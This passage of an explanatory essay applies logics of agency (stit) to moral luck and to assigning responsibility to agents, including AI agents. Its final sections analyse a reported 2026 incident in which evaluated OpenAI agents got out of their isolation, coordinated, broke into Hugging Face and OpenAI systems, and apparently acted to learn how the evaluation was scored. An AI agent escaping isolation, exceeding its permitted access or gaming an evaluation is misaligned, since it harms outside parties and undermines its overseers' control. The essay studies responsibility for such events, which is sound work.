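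Broersen gives two reasons why the law might treat the drivers differently even though they took the same risk. A blood test is only evidence of how much risk someone took, and a death will always raise the suspicion that the driver took more. Laws also have to regulate a whole society, which would not accept a 300-euro fine for a death. He admits that this involves some "scapegoat justice".

### Does the logic show that moral luck does not exist?

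The moral result follows from how Broersen defines a moral prohibition. The formula [A≥1]*Viol* puts a violation in every world that the forbidden choice leaves open, so the outcome makes no difference. Someone who believes in moral luck could call Broersen's legal formula moral instead, and the logic does not rule this out. Broersen accepts that he could arguably have found his explanation without the formalisation.

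A position in between is also possible. Broersen suggests using separate violation statements for separate rules. We could then have one for taking the risk, which is true in all three outcomes, and another for killing, which is true in only one. Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues (2019) do something similar in *I/O Logic in HOL*, in a computer formalisation of two drunk drivers. They say that both drivers violated the same obligation not to drive while drunk. But their rules for the driver who kills a child also include a ban on killing or hurting the child, which he breaks only because the child was there.

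The model's claim that the law looks only at outcomes is also inaccurate. In most countries drunk driving is an offence whether or not the police notice it, so the man who gets home has still broken the law. Many legal systems also punish reckless driving and other dangerous conduct when nobody gets hurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for attempts as for completed crimes for at least some offences.

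A more practical weakness of Broersen's moral prohibition is that it depends on what the driver believes. If the prohibition covers risks of 10% or more and the driver believes, because he is drunk, that the risk is 1%, he does not violate it. Broersen suggests that future work should also consider the risks a normal person would take, much as lawyers do when they judge negligence.

The result also depends on treating the drive as a single choice, which Broersen considers the right level of detail for the problem. But a driver can stop at any point, so we could instead model the drive as a series of choices to keep going. If each choice is a violation, the man who gets all the way home commits more violations than the one who kills someone after a kilometre. It would be absurd to blame the first man more for that reason, so anyone who counts violations has to decide first what counts as one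 choice.

### A mistake in the legal definition

Broersen then shortens the legal prohibition to

□([A≥1]φ → [A≥1]*Viol*)

This is equivalent to the longer version only when k is 1. He states the equivalence without that condition, and so concludes that the number k makes no difference to the law.

The longer version implies the shorter one. If A makes φ certain, then A also takes a risk of at least k, so by the longer version it is certain that a violation occurs if φ does. Since φ is certain, the violation is certain too.

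The argument does not work in the other direction, as the drunk driver shows. Suppose he can only drive or take a taxi, and nothing in this model counts as a legal violation, not even killing someone. Neither choice makes it certain that he hits someone, so the "if" part of the shorter version is never true, which makes the whole formula true. Hitting someone therefore counts as legally prohibited in a model without any violations. The longer version with k = 0.1 is correctly false in this model, because the driver takes a 10% risk and could kill someone without a violation.

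The shorter version therefore covers only people who make the harm certain, and misses the driver for whom Broersen designed the definition. Broersen's legal *obligation* has the opposite fault:

□(¬[A≥1]φ → [A≥1]*Viol*)

Let φ be "nobody gets hit". The driver makes this only 90% likely, so he is certain to be in violation, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A sober driver with a tiny risk of an accident would be in violation too. For a legal obligation to achieve φ with a chance of at least k, the formula should be □(¬[A≥k]φ → [A≥1](¬φ → *Viol*)). Broersen's definitions of legal prohibitions and obligations about attempts keep the longer form and do not have these problems.

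### Judging the risk instead of the harm

Gladyshev and colleagues argue that an agent can be responsible for a risk whether or not any harm follows. They compare three definitions of this responsibility, all of which require the agent to have known of a better option.

- **Risk above a threshold:** the risk was higher than some fixed number, and the agent had an option that would have kept it at or below that number. Gladyshev and colleagues proposed this definition in an earlier paper.
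- **Risk not minimised:** the agent had an option with a lower risk.
- **Risk increased:** the risk was higher than before the agent acted, and the agent had an option that would not have raised it.

For groups, they add that no smaller group within the group could have done the same.

We can apply these to their health-care program and self-driving car. Before the choice, the patient's risk of death is 60% and the car's risk of an accident is 0.001%. The table includes two thresholds because the choice of threshold matters a lot.

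| Choice | Risk | Above 20%? | Above 0.002%? | Not minimised? | Increased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | responsible | no | responsible | no |
| Treatment B | 30% | responsible | no | responsible | no |
| Treatment C | 10% | no | no | no | no |
| Car speeds up | 0.005% | no | responsible | responsible | responsible |
| Car keeps its speed | 0.001% | no | no | responsible | no |
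| Car stops | 0% | no | no | no | no |

The program should presumably be responsible for choosing A or B, and the car only for speeding up. None of the columns gives both results. A threshold of 20% works for the treatments but excuses the speeding car. A threshold of 0.002% works for the car but excuses even the worst treatment, because the definition requires an option with a risk below the threshold and no treatment has one. The threshold has to be at least 10% but below 30% for the treatments, and at least 0.001% but below 0.005% for the car, so each kind of harm would need its own threshold. Gladyshev and colleagues note that laws against endangering people usually do not specify one.

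The other two definitions need no such number, but the one that requires the lowest possible risk works only for the treatments, and the one about increasing the risk works only for the car.

Gladyshev and colleagues also suggest allowing a tolerance, so that an agent is responsible only if its risk exceeds that of a safer option by more than a fixed amount. A tolerance of 0.002 percentage points gives the right result for all six choices. (Their formula compares risks using a finite list of permitted probabilities, so the list must include a value between 10% and 30% for treatment B to count.) But this tolerance would make a doctor responsible for choosing a treatment with a 10.01% risk over one with a 10% risk, even if the first was much less painful. We still need to know what disadvantages the safer option had.

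### A risk that has already passed

The definition based on increased risk has another problem, which comes from how Gladyshev and colleagues represent probability. In their models, the probabilities at any point describe how the *last* step could have turned out, not what may happen next. They represent the untreated patient with a 60% chance of death at the starting point, which, taken literally, means the patient had a 60% chance of being dead before the program chose a treatment.

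This doesn't affect their example, but it does affect others. Suppose a patient has just survived an operation with a 60% risk of death and is now out of danger. A program then gives the patient an unnecessary drug with a 55% risk of death. The formula compares this 55% with the 60% risk that the patient has already survived, so it shows no increase in risk from the program's action. We can fix this by including "do nothing" as one of the program's options and comparing the drug with that.

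Under this definition, an agent that inherits a dangerous situation is still not responsible for leaving it as it is. Suppose one program speeds a car up and hands control to another, which keeps the same speed. The second program is not responsible because it does not increase the risk, although it could have slowed down. Responsibility therefore depends on the situation the agent happened to find, so the definition replaces outcome luck with circumstantial luck.

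### Luck in what the others do

These definitions remove the luck of rain or an unexpected pedestrian, but not all luck in how other agents behave. Gladyshev and colleagues calculate the risk from what everyone did, then ask whether the agent had an option that would have lowered the risk whatever the others did.

Take the two shooters, Alice and Bob, and suppose again that one bullet kills half the time and two always kill. Alice loads a bullet, and we judge her by whether she minimised the risk:

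- If Bob also loads a bullet, the risk of death is 100%. By loading a blank, Alice would have kept it to 50% at most, so she is responsible.
- If Bob loads a blank, the risk is 50%. Loading a blank would not have guaranteed a lower risk, since Bob might have loaded a bullet. So she is not responsible.

Alice makes the same choice and knows the same things in both cases. Under the definition, Alice and Bob are responsible as a pair in the second case because together they could have reduced the risk to zero, even though Bob did the safest thing he could. Broersen's approach avoids this result by averaging over what Alice believes Bob will do. But it requires assigning probabilities to other people's choices, which Hiller and Heitzig reject because such probabilities can give soldiers in a firing squad an excuse.

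### The case for outcome luck

Several philosophers reject the view, suggested so far, that a good definition should avoid outcome luck. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that we resent people more when they cause harm, and feel more guilt when we cause it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more to blame. He also thinks the control principle relies on a misuse of the word "luck". If a gunman shoots straight and hits his target, nobody would ordinarily call it luck, even though a freak wind could have blown the bullet off course.

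Experiments suggest that people's reactions are a weak argument for letting luck in the outcome change the blame, though they don't settle who deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that people who compared two cases with different outcomes tended to judge both agents equally blameworthy. People who saw only one case gave more blame when the outcome was worse, but almost entirely because they also thought the agent had been more negligent. They seem to have treated the harm as evidence of carelessness.

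Michael Otsuka's defence relies less on reactions and replaces the control principle with a weaker one, under which people are to blame only if they had the kind of control that would have let them avoid blame entirely. If they had it and took the risk anyway, bad luck can increase their blame. The drunk driver could have taken a taxi, so he cannot complain that his blame depends on a gamble. A careful driver who runs over a dog that darts into the road did not choose to gamble in this way and is not to blame.

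We can test for Otsuka's condition in stit too. If A is responsible, A must have had a choice that would have guaranteed not being responsible:

R → ◇[A]¬R

The table compares this with the earlier test.

| Definition | Is the verdict the same for every outcome of the agent's choice? | Could the agent have made sure of avoiding responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Active | yes | yes |
| Passive, others free | no | yes |
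| Passive, others fixed | no | not always |
| Broersen's moral prohibition | yes | only if some option has a risk below k |
| Gladyshev and colleagues' three risk definitions | not always, if other agents are involved | yes |

Passive responsibility is closest to Otsuka's view when the other agents' actions are not held fixed. It then depends on luck only for agents who turned down an option that would have ruled out the harm. If the others' actions are held fixed, an agent can be responsible even if every option risked the harm. When two robots meet in a corridor and each picks a side, A is responsible for the collision if B happens to pick the same side, whichever side A chose. So even someone who accepts that luck in the outcome can affect blame has a reason to object to blaming A.

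Robert Hartman argues that if we accept other kinds of moral luck, we should accept outcome luck too. He describes three would-be murderers with the same plan. The first sneezes and cannot pull the trigger, the second fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and the third kills her victim. Hartman thinks the first is less to blame than the second because of circumstantial luck. The second and third are as similar to each other as the first and second are, so he concludes that the second is less to blame than the third.

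In stit, these two comparisons differ clearly. The second and third make the same choice and end up in different worlds, whereas the sneeze takes away a choice that the first would have made. But this does not show that the difference matters morally. A better reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, is that the sneeze does not reduce the first woman's blame at all, because she had decided to kill and only her allergies stopped her.

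Hiller and Heitzig's other example shows that circumstantial luck is also hard to remove. Someone sees a stranger drowning and can help at once or hesitate. After hesitating, the person may get a second chance to help, or the stranger may drown first. Hiller and Heitzig argue that people who hesitate bear some responsibility even if they then rescue the stranger, and that people who refuse twice bear full responsibility. If the stranger drowns before the second chance, people who hesitated bear less than full responsibility, because they might still have helped. But some of them would have refused again, and they get less blame only because they never had to make the second decision. To remove this luck too, we would have to judge people by what they *would* have done, as Michael Zimmerman proposes. We rarely know this, and a stit model does not contain it.

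Zimmerman also separates *how many things* someone is responsible for from *how responsible* they are. The driver who kills is responsible for a death and the one who gets home is not, but both are responsible to the same degree. This seems the best way to treat the two drivers, because it explains why they have different things to answer for without making one a worse person than the other. It also uses both families of definitions, since those that require the harm to occur can help determine what an agent has to answer for, and those based on risk can help determine how bad its choice was.

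### Judging an AI agent by one incident or by its policy

We usually know little about how careful a person was, so the harm is part of our evidence. Suppose an AI agent deletes files to free up disk space, and as far as we know it is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful agent destroys something irreplaceable in 0.1% of its tasks, and a careless one does so in 5%. If the agent destroys something irreplaceable in the only task we observe, the chance that it is careless rises from 50% to 5/(5 + 0.1), or about 98%. If nothing goes wrong, the chance falls only to about 49%. Someone who thinks luck in the outcome should not change the blame can therefore still treat a single accident as important evidence of carelessness.

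But the outcome is good evidence of how careful the agent was only if we picked the task in advance. Over a million tasks, the careful agent would destroy something about 1,000 times and the careless one about 50,000 times. If someone went looking for an incident and found one, that is almost no evidence of which kind of agent was involved, because both kinds would have produced one, so we need to know how often incidents happen.

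We can often run the same software agent many times on similar tasks, so we can judge its *policy*, meaning how it tends to act across situations, instead of guessing from one result. David Enoch makes a similar point about a basketball coach choosing who takes the last shot. Whether the coach chose well depends on the probabilities at the time, not on whether the ball went in, and Enoch argues that the quality of the choice is also a better guide to future behaviour than the outcome.

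Luck also matters less when we judge people for the policies they choose. On a single trip, a car will almost certainly arrive safely under either a faster policy with a 0.005% risk of an accident or a slower one with a 0.001% risk. Over a million trips, the faster policy leads to about 50 accidents and the slower one to about 10. If the accidents are independent, chance will usually change these numbers by only about 7 and 3, respectively. A company that picks the faster policy can therefore expect about 40 extra accidents, and can hardly call them bad luck. People who accept outcome luck should mostly agree about the company with people who reject it, even if they disagree about a single trip. They may disagree again if one rare fault could affect every car at once, because a large number of trips would then no longer even out the luck.

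If outcomes do not affect blame, an agent that deletes a folder without checking for a backup acts just as badly whether or not one exists. Investigators should then treat such near misses as seriously as real losses, and look for them in runs that caused no harm. Otsuka's view allows more blame when the data is lost. This is more plausible for the company than for the software, since the company chose to take the risk and could have avoided it.

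In *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, Demirtas (2023) goes much further in rejecting outcome luck and argues that consequences are irrelevant to moral responsibility. An AI system's behavior is at most a consequence of what people did, so on this view nobody is responsible for it. Demirtas does not find this worrying, because the same argument applies to older technologies and because people can still deserve punishment or owe compensation when an AI system causes harm.

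But the same reasoning implies that the drunk driver is responsible only for choosing to drive, not for the death. Few people will accept that, and we can reject outcome luck without accepting it. Zimmerman's distinction lets us hold the driver responsible for the death without blaming him more. We can treat a company the same way if its agent deletes a hospital's only copy of its scans. The company is no more to blame than a competitor that took the same risk and was lucky, but only the company is responsible for a loss.

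## Can these logics be used on real AI systems?

Researchers have applied logics of agency to four tasks: planning what an agent should do, training an agent, checking who is responsible for an outcome, and proving general statements about agents and their duties. Their worked examples are small, such as two cars at a junction, a robot with a plant, and a grid with six positions. An incident in July 2026 that involved more than a thousand AI agents shows what applying these logics to larger systems would require.

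### Planning to avoid responsibility

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) turns definitions of responsibility into a test that an agent can apply before it acts. In the paper's model, agents act at the same time over a fixed number of steps, and nothing happens at random. Each agent knows what every agent can do but not what the others will do, and it may be unsure of the starting situation.

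An agent *anticipates* responsibility for an outcome if its plan would make it responsible in at least one starting situation it considers possible, for at least one combination of the other agents' plans. Parker and colleagues argue that the most important version of this concept uses passive responsibility with the other agents' actions held fixed.

In their main example, car 1 approaches a junction. Car 2 is nearby, but car 1 does not know whether it has already crossed. There are two steps, and at each step each car either moves or waits. If both move at the same step and neither has crossed, they collide. Suppose car 1 plans to move at once. We can test this plan for a collision as follows:

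1. Choose a starting situation that car 1 considers possible, such as one where car 2 has not crossed.
2. Choose a plan for car 2, such as moving at the first step.
3. Work out what happens. Both cars move at the first step and collide.
4. Keep car 2's plan and change car 1's. If car 1 waits, car 2 crosses and there is no collision.

Car 1 would be passively responsible for this collision, so it anticipates responsibility. If this combination had not shown that, we would have had to try the rest of the eight, which pair car 2's two possible starting positions with its four possible plans.

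The table gives the results for all four of car 1's plans.

| Car 1's plan | When it leads to a collision | Does car 1 anticipate responsibility for a collision? |
|---|---|---|
| Move, move | car 2 moves at step 1 | yes |
| Move, wait | car 2 moves at step 1 | yes |
| Wait, move | car 2 waits, then moves | yes |
| Wait, wait | never | no |

Car 1 can avoid anticipating responsibility for a collision only by never moving, but then it is actively responsible for failing to cross. Allowing more steps does not help, because car 2 might always move at the same moment as car 1. The test counts every possible behaviour of car 2, however unlikely. Parker and colleagues say it would be more intuitive to count only reasonably likely outcomes, but their model has no probabilities.

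Active responsibility is much easier to avoid. Parker and colleagues prove that an agent always has a plan under which it does not anticipate knowingly guaranteeing a given harm, and they suggest this could help build provably safe agents. But driving straight into the junction also meets this standard, because car 2 might wait.

The passive test is more useful when agents need to cooperate. Suppose two robots, A and B, stand next to different tables, and both tables have to be lifted. If only B lifts its table, A is passively responsible for the failure. If only A lifts its table, A is not responsible, because it could not have lifted B's. Lifting is therefore the only plan under which a robot anticipates no responsibility for failure. If both robots use the test, they lift both tables without communicating, although neither could have guaranteed success alone.

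Parker and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every agent follows a plan under which it anticipates no passive responsibility for a harm, the harm happens only if it was unavoidable. To see why, suppose that an avoidable harm happens anyway:

- Since nothing is left to chance, all the agents together guaranteed it. Remove agents from this group one at a time until the rest no longer guarantee the harm, and call the last agent removed *i*.
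- The remaining agents' plans now leave open some course of events without the harm. Keep everyone except *i* acting as in that course of events, but let *i* follow its actual plan. The harm then happens, because *i* and the remaining agents together guarantee it.
- So there is a case in which *i*'s plan leads to the harm and another plan would have prevented it. This means that *i* anticipated passive responsibility after all.

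The theorem helps only if every agent has such a plan. Neither of the two robots that meet in a corridor has one, because the other robot might pick either side.

Testing a plan for anticipated passive responsibility is NP-complete, like ordinary planning for a single agent with simple goals. Parker and colleagues outline how existing planning programs could run this test, but leave a full implementation to future work. The program would simulate two copies of the situation in which the other agents do the same things, and search for a case where the harm happens in one copy but not in the other. It would also need a complete list of actions and their effects. A designer can write this list for a junction, but would struggle to write one for a language-model agent that can issue any command it can write.

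### Planning against an unpredictable environment

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) replaces fixed plans with *strategies*, which can respond to events, so a car can wait until it sees the other car cross. The paper also treats everything outside the agent as a single environment, which may do anything the modeller has not ruled out.

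In their example, a robot looks after a plant for a day. It can water the plant in the morning, in the evening or both, and it may rain at any time. Suppose the plant should be watered exactly once. The robot waters it in the morning, and then it rains in the evening. If the robot had never watered the plant, the rain would have been enough, so the robot is passively responsible for the extra watering. As with the vase and the hail, the robot's responsibility depends on weather that it could not have predicted.

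De Giacomo and colleagues therefore define *inexcusable* passive responsibility. The agent must have had another strategy that would have prevented the outcome and that *dominated* its actual strategy, meaning that it would have done at least as well whatever the environment did. The robot that waters the plant in the morning has an excuse, because never watering it would fail on a dry day and so does not dominate the robot's strategy.

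An agent avoids inexcusable responsibility exactly when its strategy is *best-effort*, meaning that no other strategy is at least as good in every case and better in some. A best-effort strategy always exists, so an agent can always meet this standard. But the standard does not always help the agent choose, since more than one strategy can be best-effort, as with the two sides of the corridor.

The standard also ignores how likely each case is. It excuses the robot that put the vase outside because hail was less likely than a leak, which seems right. But it would also excuse the robot if hail were far more likely than a leak, because the vase would still be safer outside in some weather.

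Best-effort planning can lead to reckless behavior if the goal is badly specified. Suppose car 1's goal is to cross without a collision. Waiting forever is then no longer best-effort, because it never succeeds. But under this goal, a crash and a failure to cross are equally bad. If neither car has crossed by the last step, a best-effort car has to drive out, since waiting is certain to fail and driving might succeed. To prevent this, the designer has to rank the outcomes instead of just dividing them into successes and failures.

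Another problem arises when we assign responsibility after the event. We can see what the environment did, but not what it would have done if the agent had acted differently. De Giacomo and colleagues hold the agent responsible if it would be responsible under *some* environment strategy that fits what happened. One such strategy is "it rains in the evening only if the robot watered the plant in the morning". The robot therefore counts as passively responsible for the rain. The inexcusable version avoids this result, because it is also possible that it rains only if the robot did *not* water the plant.

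De Giacomo and colleagues give algorithms for all these definitions. In the worst case, the time needed to test for inexcusable responsibility grows doubly exponentially with the length of the descriptions of the outcome and the environment. As an example of doubly exponential growth, 2 to the power 2⁵ is about 4 billion, and 2 to the power 2⁶ is about 18 billion billion. The worst-case time needed to test for ordinary passive responsibility grows more slowly with the length of the outcome's description, but no more slowly with the length of the environment's description.

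### Training an agent that has a duty

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Researchers usually model its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the chance of each next state, and the rewards. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state.

We can translate a process like this into a stit tree. The starting state becomes the first moment, the available actions become the agent's choices, and each possible result becomes a branch. A state that the agent visits twice becomes two moments. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) use this translation from their earlier work to train an agent that has a duty as well as a task. For example, a home-care robot might get rewards for finishing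 its tasks quickly, while a separate rule requires it to serve breakfast after the shower on most days.

In one test, a robot moves around a grid and has a duty to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 85%. The algorithm starts with a policy that fulfils this duty, then goes through the states one by one. At each state, it rules out actions that would bring the probability below 85% and picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward. It stops after a full pass through the states with no changes.

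Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on a four-state model and a six-state grid, and it took less than 0.2 seconds. On the grid, it settled on a policy that fulfilled the duty but did not earn the highest possible reward. Adding random exploration helped it find the best policy, but in no more than 42 out of 100 runs. They knew which policy was best because they had checked every one, which is impossible for larger models. A model with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ policies.

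Their proof that the algorithm always preserves the duty has a gap. When the algorithm considers a new action, it calculates what would happen if the agent took that action once and then returned to its old policy. But under the new policy, the agent would take that action every time it is in the same state. Suppose a robot at its charging dock can either try to deliver medicine, which works 90% of the time, or wait, which earns more reward. Its duty is to deliver the medicine with a probability of at least 50%. If the robot waited once and then tried to deliver, it would still succeed 90% of the time, so the algorithm allows it to wait. But the new policy makes the robot wait every time, so it never delivers the medicine. To prevent this, the algorithm should recalculate the probability under the new policy before accepting it. Makarova and Abbas did check the final policies in their experiments.

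Stit plays only a small part in the method. It gives a precise meaning to "the agent ought to see to it that", but Makarova and Abbas note that their main theorem does not use the machinery specific to stit. They also treat all other agents as part of the environment's chance behaviour, so the method cannot address how several agents share responsibility.

### Checking who was responsible

*Model checking* means calculating whether a formula is true in a particular finite model. Gladyshev and colleagues prove that model checking for their logic of risk takes polynomial time. The number of steps is roughly the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. This suggests the method would work for large systems, but both quantities can be enormous.

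The formula is long because their definitions include conditions such as "there was a joint action that would have reduced the risk". In their logic, this is shorthand for "joint action 1 would have reduced the risk, or joint action 2 would have", and so on for every joint action. If *n* agents have two actions each, there are 2ⁿ joint actions, which is 8 for three agents and over a million for twenty.

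Their definitions also require that no smaller group could have reduced the risk, so the list has to include the joint actions of every smaller group. Each agent is either outside the group, in it and taking one action, or in it and taking the other. This makes 3ⁿ cases for n agents, or nearly 3.5 billion for twenty.

The model grows in a similar way, because it must specify the result of every joint action in every state. An algorithm can therefore be fast relative to the size of its input and still be useless because the input is too large to write down. This problem does not arise in the examples that Gladyshev and colleagues use, the three medical treatments and the car on the motorway, because each has only one agent.

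Mu and Najib show that their method for dividing responsibility needs only *polynomial space*, which limits how much memory the calculation uses but not how long it takes. To find one agent's share, their algorithm goes through every group of the other agents, reusing the same memory each time. There are only two such groups for the two cars in the snow (the other car, and nobody), but over a million when there are 21 agents. They also show how to find stable combinations of strategies for agents that care about both their rewards and their share of responsibility. For simple goals, this needs only polynomial space too.

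We can often use symmetry to avoid listing every combination of actions. If twenty agents are interchangeable and only the number that act matters, there are 21 cases to check instead of over a million. This works less well when agents have different roles.

### Proving general statements

Meder translated a stit logic with time into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. Isabelle's automated tools can then search for proofs and counterexamples. Meder combined this logic with *input/output logic*, which derives duties from rules of the form "in situation a, x is obligatory". In one test, an emergency in a hospital requires one person to lock the windows and another to open the security doors. Isabelle's tools proved that the two together have a duty to see that both are done.

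Another of Meder's examples shows how much the results depend on the rules. Two assassins pull the trigger, but one gun does not work. The only rule in the model is a ban on killing, so only the assassin whose gun works breaks a rule. Few people would conclude that attempted murder is allowed, so someone has to notice that the model lacks a rule against it.

The logic's usual assumption that time never ends also caused problems for the automated tools, because it made every model infinite. Meder dropped this assumption, but some of the logic's axioms could then no longer be proved. Some other proof searches ran out of time. Meder also left it to future work to prove that the translation is faithful, so we cannot be sure that everything proved in Isabelle holds in the original logic.

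Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, present a logic of time, duties, and the actions of individuals and of the group of all agents. They prove that it has a complete set of axioms and is decidable, unlike group stit, which also covers the groups in between. The logic can express the legal power to change what someone ought to do, and duties that last until something happens, such as paying interest until one has repaid a loan. They developed it to analyse legal relations, but a company's duty to monitor its agents until a test is over has the same form as the duty to pay interest.

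### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also built on other agents' work to gain access to OpenAI's own research computers.

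California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, November 2026).

Before applying any definition of responsibility to these events, an investigator would have to decide what goes into the model:

- **Who counts as an agent?** We could treat each running program as an agent, which gives about 1,200 of them, or treat all the copies of one model as a single agent. OpenAI and Hugging Face also made choices that affected the outcome.
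- **Which choices were open?** We could sort the agents' commands into a few types, such as joining the attack and staying out. Language models usually select their words partly at random, so investigators could restart an agent many times from the same point and see how often it joins.
- **What would have happened otherwise?** This depends on how many agents the attack needed and whether some of them had special roles.

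If we treat the random selection of words in the second question as an uncontrolled event, each agent has only one choice, which can lead to different commands by chance. Then no agent could have chosen otherwise, so none is responsible under any stit definition. To hold individual agents responsible, we have to count each agent's randomly selected command as its own choice.

### Did any single agent make a difference?

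Suppose 1,200 agents could each join the break-in or stay out, 700 joined, and the break-in succeeds if at least a certain number join. We do not know the actual threshold, but we can see how the results depend on it.

The table includes *contributive responsibility*, which Parker and colleagues use when nobody is responsible under the other definitions. It amounts to the NESS test, which requires the agent to be a necessary member of some group that guaranteed the outcome.

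| Agents needed | Actively responsible alone | Passively responsible alone, others fixed | Fewest participants who could have stopped it by staying out | Contributively responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | each of the 700 | nobody | 700 | each of the 700 |
| 100 | nobody | nobody | 601 | each of the 700 |
| 700 | nobody | each of the 700 | 1 | each of the 700 |

In the middle row, no single agent made a difference. If any one of them had stayed out, the other 699 would still have been far more than necessary. So there is a responsibility gap under both the active and the passive definition, and there would be one for any required number of participants from 2 to 699.

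Contributive responsibility closes this gap and excludes the agents that did not join. Parker and colleagues prove that at least one agent is always responsible for an avoidable outcome under this definition, but the result holds only if the model leaves out chance. If the break-in could have failed even with every agent taking part, no group guaranteed it, so no agent is contributively responsible. We could still apply the definition to the *risk* of a break-in.

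We do not learn much from dividing responsibility equally either. Under Mu and Najib's measure, each participant's share is 1/700, or about 0.14%, in every row, whether one agent could have carried out the attack alone or all 700 were necessary.

The real agents were probably not interchangeable, since OpenAI's account describes some of them building on the work of others. Perhaps one agent made a discovery that the rest relied on. That agent may have been essential, or another might have made the same discovery an hour later. To find out, investigators would need detailed logs, and ideally would rerun the events without that agent.

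The planning test gives a clearer answer than these backward-looking definitions. Suppose 100 agents are needed, and one agent is deciding whether to join. Exactly 99 others might join, in which case its choice would decide the outcome. It therefore anticipates passive responsibility if it joins, but not if it stays out. After the event, each agent might be excused because it made no difference, but it could not have relied on this excuse beforehand. If all 1,200 agents had used the test, none would have joined.

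However, an agent can use this test only to avoid outcomes that it already counts as harmful. METR found that the agents seemed to act mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. If they did not count breaking into another company's systems as harmful, a better planning method would not have stopped them.

### Copies of one model

Rong and Ding state independence of agents as the condition that all joint actions are possible. This condition is doubtful for copies of one model. If 1,200 copies receive identical input and respond deterministically, they either all join or all stay out, so only two joint actions are possible instead of 2¹²⁰⁰.

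Like the server agents that ran on the same schedule, each copy then counts as guaranteeing the whole attack by joining, even though it has no influence over the others. It makes more sense to treat the copies as a single agent making a single choice.

In the Hugging Face case, about 500 of the agents that communicated did not join the attack. If the agents were copies of one model, random variation or differences in what they had read must have led them to act differently. It may therefore be reasonable to assume that every combination of choices was possible.

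But independence in stit concerns only what is *possible*. Definitions based on probability also require us to know how likely each combination of choices was. If each of the 1,200 agents had joined with the same probability, 7/12, regardless of what the others did, a rerun would almost always have between 650 and 750 participants. If most of them were responding to the same few messages, one run might have 700 participants and the next might have none. The agents that wrote those messages would then have made far more difference than the typical participant. We cannot distinguish these situations using only the number of participants in a single run.

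### The developer's earlier choices

A model that begins when the agents decide whether to join leaves out the decisions that put them in that position. We can add an earlier moment, when OpenAI chooses whether to run the evaluation and how securely to isolate the agents.

OpenAI is not actively responsible for the break-in, because its choice did not guarantee one. The agents might have stayed out. But if OpenAI had not run the evaluation, these agents could not have attacked Hugging Face, so the company is passively responsible when the others' choices are left free. This result does not depend on how many agents the attack needed, whether we count copies separately, or whether their choices were independent. It is much easier to establish than the responsibility of any single agent.

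The definition of passive responsibility is too easy to meet. If Hugging Face could have installed a defence that would have kept every attacker out, it would also be passively responsible for the break-in, although it was the victim. To distinguish the two companies, we need to know what each had a duty to do.

California's allegation concerns both knowledge and duty. Whether the attack was *foreseeable* depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known about how its agents might behave. Epistemic stit can express this, but only documents, testimony and earlier test results can show whether it was true. Whether the safeguards were *inadequate* depends on how much they reduced the risk and how much risk is acceptable. Experiments, such as testing similar agents under stricter isolation, can help to show how much the safeguards reduced the risk, but how much risk is acceptable is a legal question.

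| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| If the attack needed 100 agents, could any one of them have stopped it? | calculation in a model |
| How many agents did it need, and did some have special roles? | logs and reruns |
| Would stricter isolation have prevented it? | experiments |
| Did OpenAI know that the isolation might fail? | documents and testimony |
| How much protection did OpenAI owe to other companies? | law |
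| Who should pay for the damage? | law |

A model can still help a court or an investigator by showing which disputed facts matter. We need to know how many agents were necessary for the attack to judge whether one of them made a difference, but not to establish that OpenAI could have prevented it. A court could therefore consider the company's duties without settling that number. Since the lawsuit is against OpenAI, the court could also leave open whether the agents themselves can be to blame.
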